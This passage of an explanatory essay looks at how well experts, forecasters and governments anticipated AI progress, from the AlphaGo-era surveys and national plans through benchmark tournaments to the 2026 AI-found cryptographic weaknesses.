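The last two columns describe nearly the same event, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet their 2023 dates were 69 years apart. A subtler difference in wording also changed the answers. Respondents who named the year by which the probability would reach 50% gave answers that implied a wait of 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. Both gaps are larger than the 13 years by which the main date moved between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts kept the wording nearly constant from survey to survey, so the surveys are better for tracking changes of opinion than for choosing a date to plan around.

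### Did AlphaGo or ChatGPT change the dates?

AI Impacts began its first survey seven weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and nobody had surveyed the same people before the match. Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey covered a different group. Walsh (2017) reports in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of their 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 came from a list of the most-cited AI researchers.

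The AI experts in Toby Walsh's survey gave a median of 2061 and the roboticists 2065, both later than Müller and Bostrom's figure, although Walsh thought recent advances might have led experts to predict earlier dates. The two surveys had different respondents, which could explain the later dates, so the results do not rule out an effect from AlphaGo, but they show no sign of a surge in optimism.

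A better test is to ask the same people twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that did this with a small group first surveyed in 2016. Between the surveys, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and AlphaStar. The group's 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could be chance. Across the whole 2019 survey, forecasts for several near-term milestones moved earlier. These researchers seem to have expected more successes on particular tasks without concluding that general AI was closer, which is the opposite of the first-step fallacy.

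The main forecast date moved 13 years earlier between the second and third AI Impacts surveys. ChatGPT appeared in that interval, in November 2022, as did GPT-4 and two widely signed letters about the dangers of AI. AI Impacts also widened its sample from two publication venues to six, though respondents from the new venues gave similar answers. The shift in opinion was real, but the surveys cannot show how much of it ChatGPT caused.

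Forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers already expected AI to do most of these tasks within a decade, so the forecasts could not move much earlier. Still, most of the 13-year shift must come from researchers changing their minds about something other than these tasks.

Websites such as Metaculus, where people can revise their forecasts at any time, provide a more continuous record. In the spring of 2022, the median date on Metaculus for "weakly general AI", a system that can pass a short list of varied tests, moved roughly a decade earlier. Google had just announced its language model PaLM, OpenAI its image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind its multi-purpose system Gato. These announcements came within about six weeks, so nobody can tell which one changed the forecasters' minds.

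OpenAI's announcement of o3 visibly raised forecasts in one survey. At the end of 2024, AI Digest was collecting forecasts of benchmark scores for December 2025 when OpenAI announced the model. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's announced score on FrontierMath exceeded the median forecast from before the announcement. Later respondents forecast much higher scores. The median for the whole survey was 40%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%.

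The announcement therefore moved forecasts towards the right answer, even though the released version of o3 did much worse. This is a single case, and the forecasts were about the next score on the same benchmark, which is the easiest thing to infer from a result.

### Milestones that researchers dated in 2016

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones. Ten years later, many of the answers can be compared with events.

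| Milestone | 50% date given in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | About 2022 | No robot could do this by 2022 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of ranked players in 2019 but did not reliably beat the very best |
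| Write a history essay that earns high grades at secondary school | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper; the best human score was 90 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | About 2059 | Models proved many such theorems in 2026, mostly on questions that people had posed |

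Researchers' forecasts were roughly right for games, too early for laundry, a few years too late for essays and about 25 years too late for the Putnam. Their forecast of 2059 for the mathematics research milestone is harder to score because the definition required the machine to choose its own theorems, but it now looks decades too late.

Only 24 to 52 people answered each of these questions, so a single date is not a reliable measure of what the field thought. But some dates were too early and others too late. The errors depend strongly on the subject, and the two largest are both in mathematics.

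When AI Impacts repeated 18 of the 2016 questions, respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. The later dates don't necessarily reflect growing pessimism, because forecasters have to give a new date once an earlier one passes without success, and the survey still included tasks that AI could arguably do already.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmarks let forecasters find out within a year or two whether they were right. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had helped create MMLU, offered prize money for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Professional forecasters made predictions on the site Hypermind, and Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* gives the first results.

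| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Steinhardt had been surprised by how much progress the forecasters expected on MATH over the four years, but they had expected too little. Google's Minerva, the model that beat their forecast of 12.7%, appeared on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier that forecast would have been slightly too high. A sudden jump will often make forecasters who extrapolate a smooth trend look foolish, even if they looked sensible just before it.

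Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give, which made some misses look worse. Steinhardt therefore also had a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record that used different software. Samotsvety had given only about a 25% chance that MATH scores would exceed 50.3% by 2026. Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022.

In July 2022, after the surprise, Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, which he later checked in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH record had risen to 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU record was somewhat above his median. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Minerva's results had not led Steinhardt or Metaculus to expect too much. But a reader of his first post noticed that Metaculus's expected date for a gold medal at the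 Mathematical Olympiad had hardly moved.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI, but not everything connected with it. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis for Open Philanthropy, found no bias when it pooled all the questions in a Metaculus contest. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

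### The Olympiad forecast and its Brier score

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 participants. Some were specialists. Others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier tournaments. By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

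| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, so o is 1, and the superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the specialists' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

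If no system had reached that level in time, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the specialists 0.007, and both would have looked excellent. One question is therefore weak evidence of skill. The specialists' forecast was better if the true chance in 2022 was above about 5.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, but nobody can observe that chance directly.

Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but not as strong as they seem. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. They were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If the other three always happened when the least likely one did, the chance would be about 1 in 43. The superforecasters were probably too cautious about AI, but the four misses may reflect a single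 large mistake.

Superforecasters and specialists were both too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected cheaper hydrogen from renewable electricity than the world had in 2024, and far more machinery for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Those rules work well when most questions concern rare events and slow trends, but they miss sudden advances such as Minerva.

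### The expert panel and the Millennium Prize Problems

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the monthly survey that the institute now runs with a standing group of experts. In August and September 2025, just after the Olympiad gold medals, the institute asked the panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. They include the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, and mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

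In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert put the chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

The resolution rule makes it unclear whether that was another large underestimate. A solution counts only when the Clay Institute recognises it, which requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, so one from September 2026 can't count before late 2028. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027. If no solution counts by then, his Brier score will be 0.0004, almost perfect, even though AI did in 2026 what the question was meant to test. His 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median,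 better reflects what he thought of the technology.

In their written reasons, panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that a solution might be a year or a year and a half away. He was nearly right, although OpenAI was the first to find one. Panelists with low forecasts tended to ignore the statement or dismiss it as corporate talk. Many also argued that an Olympiad problem, which a gifted student can solve in an afternoon with known techniques, has little in common with a problem that can take a whole career. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

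Metaculus's forecasters moved in the wrong direction. Between January 2025 and June 2026, their median date for an AI system to settle one of the problems moved from December 2033 to December 2035. But only 14 people had answered at the start of that period and 17 by the end, and the question requires a peer-reviewed proof by an AI working alone.

In spring 2026 the panel also gave dates for artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms most top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

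After nine months of rapid AI progress, panel members who had also answered in summer 2025 raised their forecasts of AI's importance by 2040 only slightly. On a ten-point scale of historical importance, where 8 means a technology like electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Their short-term forecasts quickly became outdated. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

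### Wrong dates and wrong consequences

A forecaster can be wrong about when a milestone will be reached, or right about the date but wrong about what will follow. These mistakes need different remedies, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

| Forecast | Date of the milestone | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer chess champion by 1967 | 30 years too early | He and his colleagues expected insight into the core of human thought; Deep Blue could only play chess |
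| Tournament, 2022: Olympiad gold by 2025 | Forecasters thought it very unlikely | The published results give no forecast of what a gold medal would lead to |
| AI Digest survey: benchmark scores for 2025 | Mostly close | AI companies earned almost twice as much as forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the forecast |
| Expert panel, 2025: Millennium problems | Olympiad gold had already happened | Models solved two of the problems within 15 months, though the Clay Institute cannot yet recognise them |

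The third row comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were nearly exact for FrontierMath and a set of machine-learning research problems. They underestimated scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points and overestimated scores on a programming benchmark by 7.

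They predicted the benchmark scores roughly correctly, and their main errors were about AI's wider effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the gap. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

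Epoch AI also found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's scores well and still be badly wrong about what those scores will lead to, as Geoffrey Hinton was about radiologists. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions that the institute could check had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks.

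To measure the second mistake properly, researchers would have to ask conditional questions in advance, such as how likely a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem would be within two years of an Olympiad gold. Hardly anyone did so before the milestones in this history. The claim that milestones mislead people is mostly about what follows a milestone, and that is where there is the least evidence.

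### Too early at first, too late since?

The forecasts on record roughly fit a pattern in which early experts expected AI too soon and recent ones too late. Simon, Good, Minsky and most of Michie's respondents were too early. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected progress in mathematics and language to come later than it did, as several experts had with Go.

There are large exceptions, however. Most company forecasts of driverless cars in the 2010s were too early, and so were forecasts by the researchers who expected laundry-folding robots by 2022. Recent forecasts have been too late mainly for tasks that a model can do on a computer and that somebody can score. Where progress depends on hardware, regulation or customers, some have been too early and others too late.

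People often attribute late forecasts to memories of past hype, and the historical part of that explanation is sound. Muehlhauser quotes several accounts of researchers who learned from the 1960s to guard against exaggeration. Some of the expert panel's low forecasters discounted Hassabis's prediction because it came from a company, and earlier promises may well have taught them to do so.

But if memory were the main cause, senior researchers should give later dates than junior ones. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found no relationship between seniority and forecasts. Half the respondents had worked in the field for six years or less, too short a time to remember the expert-systems boom. These newer researchers could have inherited their teachers' caution, so the result does not rule out memory as the main cause. The survey also found a much larger difference, still unexplained,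 between regions. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% date 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

People extend recent trends, but language models improved in jumps. This simpler explanation fits the benchmark forecasts better. According to Steinhardt, many superforecasters gave low first forecasts for MATH because they did not know about Minerva, and they raised them in the next round. In a 1963 passage quoted by Muehlhauser, Claude Shannon wrote that people extrapolate in straight lines while technology tends to grow exponentially, so prophecies are often far too conservative. But at the time, several of his colleagues were making forecasts that turned out to be decades too early.

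Nobody can yet score the forecasts that matter most. The 2047 date from the AI Impacts survey and the expert panel's 2050 are decades away, and even then a single outcome would not refute a 50% forecast. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

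## How governments responded, 2016 to 2026

Governments rarely publish dated forecasts of AI progress, so their plans and budgets are the best record of what they expected. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 is a useful test case because South Korea, the United States and China all published AI plans within sixteen months of it.

### South Korea's trillion won

The AlphaGo match in Seoul ended on 15 March 2016. Two days later the South Korean government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won, about $860 million, in AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said that Korean society was "ironically lucky", because thanks to the "AlphaGo shock" it had learned the importance of AI "before it is too late". Her remarks appear in a *Nature* report quoted in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*. *Nature* could not tell at first whether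 the money was new.

The government would probably have spent most of the trillion won anyway. In *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a 2016 paper on investment priorities in AI, 이동욱 (Lee Dong-wook) of KISTEP, a state institute for science planning, projected the cost of existing programmes through 2020. The total was 744.1 billion won, which left only about 260 billion of the trillion as extra money. If all of the extra fell in the four years after 2016, annual funding would average about 216 billion won instead of 152 billion, a 42% rise that is substantial but much smaller than the headline figure suggested.

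The paper also shows that little of the existing budget went to machine learning, the kind of AI that had won the match. In 2016 the government was spending 135.2 billion won on AI research, of which 47.6 billion went to brain science and 2.9 billion, or about 2%, to machine learning. When the KISTEP researcher asked experts to compare the core technologies of AI two at a time, machine learning came out as the most important. The paper recommended putting the extra money into machine learning and two other neglected fields.

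Some academics also objected that the money would go to industry instead of universities, according to Behind the Black. The plan's centrepiece was a research institute run by companies. Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* lists six founding companies, including Samsung, LG Electronics and Hyundai Motor, and says each planned to invest about 3 billion won. Their combined 18 billion won was less than 2% of the government's pledge. The science ministry said it would pay for the institute's main research projects once the companies had set it up, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*.

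In August 2016 the government announced another AI project, worth 768 billion won, which may have overlapped with the first pledge. By then ministries and companies were competing hard for the money, and the KISTEP paper mentions reports of applicants relabelling existing projects as AI. The possible overlap and relabelling make it hard to tell how much extra AI research the pledge paid for.

The AlphaGo match clearly affected the timing of South Korea's announcement. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the strategy as a response to soaring public attention. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the NZ Herald that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" after the match, and that the government had paid the field little attention before. But *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*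 (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) traces the form of the response to a model of state-led development that the country has followed since its first five-year plan in 1962. Given that history, the government might well have backed AI in the same way a year or two later without AlphaGo.

Later South Korean governments spent far more on AI. They introduced a national strategy in 2019 and a programme called the Digital New Deal in 2020. The AI budget proposed for 2026 was 10 trillion won, about 50 times the yearly average of the 2016 pledge, and The Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* reported criticism that it lacked concrete plans. President Lee Jae Myung announced 21.3 trillion won for 2027, covering AI, chips and data centres, according to Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*. The categories differ from those of 2016, so the sums are only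 roughly comparable. The 2016 government had concluded from a board game match that AI would matter a great deal to the country's economy. That conclusion was right, though one match was thin evidence for it.

### Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment"?

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that AlphaGo's victories affected China much as Sputnik had affected the United States. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the shock led the United States to found NASA within ten months. More than 280 million Chinese viewers watched AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, though Kai-Fu Lee conceded that the excitement that year "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, and less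 than two months later the Chinese government issued a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Two professors who had advised the Chinese government also connected the plan with Go, speaking anonymously to the *New York Times*. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI* repeated their account, as did *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), an Oxford study of Chinese AI policy, so all three publications rely on the same source. The advisers were well placed to know what had impressed officials, but outsiders cannot check what they said.

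The dates help to separate two versions of the claim.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | China starts "Internet Plus", a digital programme later linked to AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three Chinese government bodies issue a plan for the robotics industry |
| July 2016 | China names 15 science "megaprojects" for 2030; AI is not one of them |
| February 2017 | China adds AI as the sixteenth megaproject and agrees to fund a laboratory led by the search company Baidu |
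| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 8 July 2017 | China's cabinet, the State Council, completes the national AI plan, which it releases on 20 July |

Ke Jie's defeat cannot have started the plan. The State Council completed the document about six weeks after his last game, very little time for a text involving so many ministries. The *New York Times* had reported in May that China was preparing a new multibillion-dollar programme and had already spent billions on AI research, according to Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*.

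Lee Sedol's defeat is a more plausible cause. Ding calls it "one turning point" but also shows that the plan formalised work already under way. Local governments and companies already had AI plans, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion fund a month before the national plan appeared. Most of the programmes Ding lists date from after March 2016, so AlphaGo could have influenced them as well, which weakens the common argument that they refute the Sputnik story. The list of megaprojects is better evidence against a sudden change of course, because the government named these scientific priorities for 2030 four months after the match and left AI out.

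In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese law and policy, called the plan "not a moonshot" but a product of central planning. He said the Moon programme had one clear objective, while the Chinese plan resembled a long list of wishes, some included to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. His co-authors Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the Ministry of Science and Technology was driving the plan because it was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant.

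This explanation fits the text well, but officials can have bureaucratic motives and still be impressed by a game. AlphaGo probably helped existing advocates of an AI programme win support for it, but there is little sign that AlphaGo determined what the programme contained.

### What the Chinese plan contained

The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), never mentions Go or AlphaGo. This omission is weak evidence about the plan's origins, since a Chinese state document would be unlikely to credit an American company's publicity event. The plan's lack of any target for general AI is more informative. The closest passages concern research on brain-inspired "human-like intelligence" and on combined human-machine systems whose learning and reflection should "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

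The plan's dated targets were mostly economic. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Ding calculated that the 2020 target required the industry to grow tenfold in three years. The plan organised research under a scheme called "1 + N". The "1" was the new AI megaproject, and the "N" stood for existing national programmes in areas such as chips, brain science and quantum computing, which were to add or expand work on AI. Officials were also to make full use of existing funds.

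The State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and called for research on the security of AI systems and rules on who is responsible when they cause harm. Among the risks, officials were to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. China's government thus treated AI as an industry in which China should catch up, and as a tool for problems such as health care for an ageing population, rather than concluding from AlphaGo that machines would soon match people at everything.

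### The White House reports of October 2016

Kai-Fu Lee points out that most Americans barely noticed the match, so the United States had no comparable shock. The White House began a series of public workshops on AI that spring. In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, published two reports.

One of them, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, lists milestones at which machines first surpassed people: chess in 1997, trivia in 2011, Atari games in 2013, image and speech recognition in 2015, and Go in 2016. The Council thought such milestones were coming faster. It accepted the 2015 date for image recognition, which later, more careful comparisons found to be about five years too early. But it drew no large conclusion from the list. It described Watson and AlphaGo as narrow AI, because each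 was designed for one task and would need a lot of re-engineering to do anything else.

This was correct for Watson, as hospitals were finding out. It was only partly true for AlphaGo once AlphaZero appeared fourteen months later, because the design could be reused for other games but the trained network could not.

In the other report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive for "at least decades". Lighthill had judged general intelligence remote in 1973 partly because programs played chess badly, and the Council reached a similar conclusion even though a program now played Go very well. The Council's reasoning was better because it considered whether the system worked on other tasks.

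Its summary of expert opinion was less careful. The report cites Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Someone who gives even odds by 2040 must also see a considerable chance of it within twenty years. The summary's phrase "at least decades" leaves out that chance, which a government that plans for unlikely disasters such as pandemics needs to know about.

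The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the government's near-term policies should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended addressing existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and funding research on longer-term ones. The strategic plan accordingly included research on how to keep AI systems safe if they became able to improve themselves.

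This argument is reasonable for preparations that can wait until advanced AI is near, but a government needs years to hire specialists and learn how to test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced state institutes for that purpose only in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared.

### What the Council wanted to watch for

The Council did not regard milestones as useless. It recommended that a government committee monitor them and report regularly to senior officials, and that companies warn the government when one was likely to be reached soon. It had also asked researchers which events would suggest that general AI was approaching. They gave three kinds of answer:

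- A single system succeeds at broader and less structured tasks. The example was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person.
- One method replaces several that researchers had needed for different kinds of problem.
- Researchers solve a specific technical problem, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned on one task to many others.

The Council's list was a much better guide to general progress than the famous games, since every item on it concerns transfer. No robot yet matches a person across the full range of household cleaning, but language models met the second and third items within about seven years. By 2023, GPT-4 was doing work for which researchers had previously built several separate systems. An official following the list would by then have had good reason to reconsider the estimate of "at least decades".

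### Did the games mislead officials?

The documents from 2016 and 2017 give little support to the idea that AlphaGo led governments to expect too much. None of the three predicted general AI soon. South Korea and China expected AI to become important to their economies, and it did. South Korea's mistakes were mainly about spending, such as announcing a total that consisted mostly of existing programmes. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* presented South Korea as an example of Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The South Korean government's current spending fits the second half of that law.

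The opposite error is easier to find, at least in the United States. Because AlphaGo was narrow, the Council could treat its success as having little to do with long-term risk. A Go program did threaten nobody. But if milestones were coming faster, as the Council believed, that was a reason to take the more worrying forecasts seriously, and the Council did not treat it as one. This was a mild form of the AI effect, though the Council had defensible reasons for its position. No one can tell whether American policy would have been different without the famous games, since many experts shared the same view of general AI for other reasons.

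All these judgments required extrapolation. An official who inferred a danger from a win at Go had to assume that the methods would transfer, that someone would apply them to something harmful, and that existing defences would fail. In 2026, officials could infer a danger from some AI results with far fewer assumptions.

### Mythos and the two halves of hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme named Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Outsiders had reason to check Anthropic's claim, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell freely is also advertising its power.

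That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It distinguished finding flaws in a program from exploiting them, or turning them into working attacks, two skills that the headlines had combined. For example, an attacker might notice that a program accepts a file that is too long, then build a file that uses this mistake to take control of the computer. Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear whether Mythos brought a practical gain in finding them.

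A model that is much better at exploiting known flaws makes it more urgent to install updates, because attackers can exploit a flaw sooner after it is announced. A model that finds many new flaws also threatens fully updated systems. On the June evidence, the alarm was justified for one skill and uncertain for the other. That month, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

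### HAWK

The next month, evidence of AI ability came from an actual discovery rather than a benchmark. On 28 July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard, and had survived two years of expert review. The model took 60 hours to find the attack, at a usage cost of about $100,000.

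The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. For illustration, breaking a 128-bit scheme takes about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) steps, while breaking a 64-bit scheme takes about 2^64 (1.8 × 10^19). At 10^15 steps a second, the first would take about 11 quadrillion years and the second about five hours. A real attack also needs other resources, such as memory.

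HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the security site PostQuantum.com. Since nobody had deployed the scheme, the attack harmed no one and probably prevented a weak standard. But an attacker with the same ability could have attacked a scheme already in use. Even if the model failed on many other schemes first, that offers little protection, because an attacker needs only one success.

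### The December cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

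The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The news site *The Record* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The British agency also saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation matters because outsiders could not examine the findings, and both companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models.

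A weakness in an algorithm that is in use is a problem for the people who rely on it, whatever else the model that found it can do. Officials therefore did not have to decide whether these models were generally intelligent, or whether skill at mathematics carries over to planning or common sense. The remaining uncertainties were practical, such as how long an attack would take and who else could find it.

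Secrecy made those questions hard for the public to answer. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance, yet the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. The report offered Bitcoin's owners limited reassurance, because Bitcoin's signatures use a different kind of cryptography.

According to the *New York Times*, the NSA also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. A pause would give network operators more time to switch, but only if nobody else made the same discovery in the meantime. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure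 but opposed slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint announcement supports her point, because two competing companies had found such weaknesses independently.
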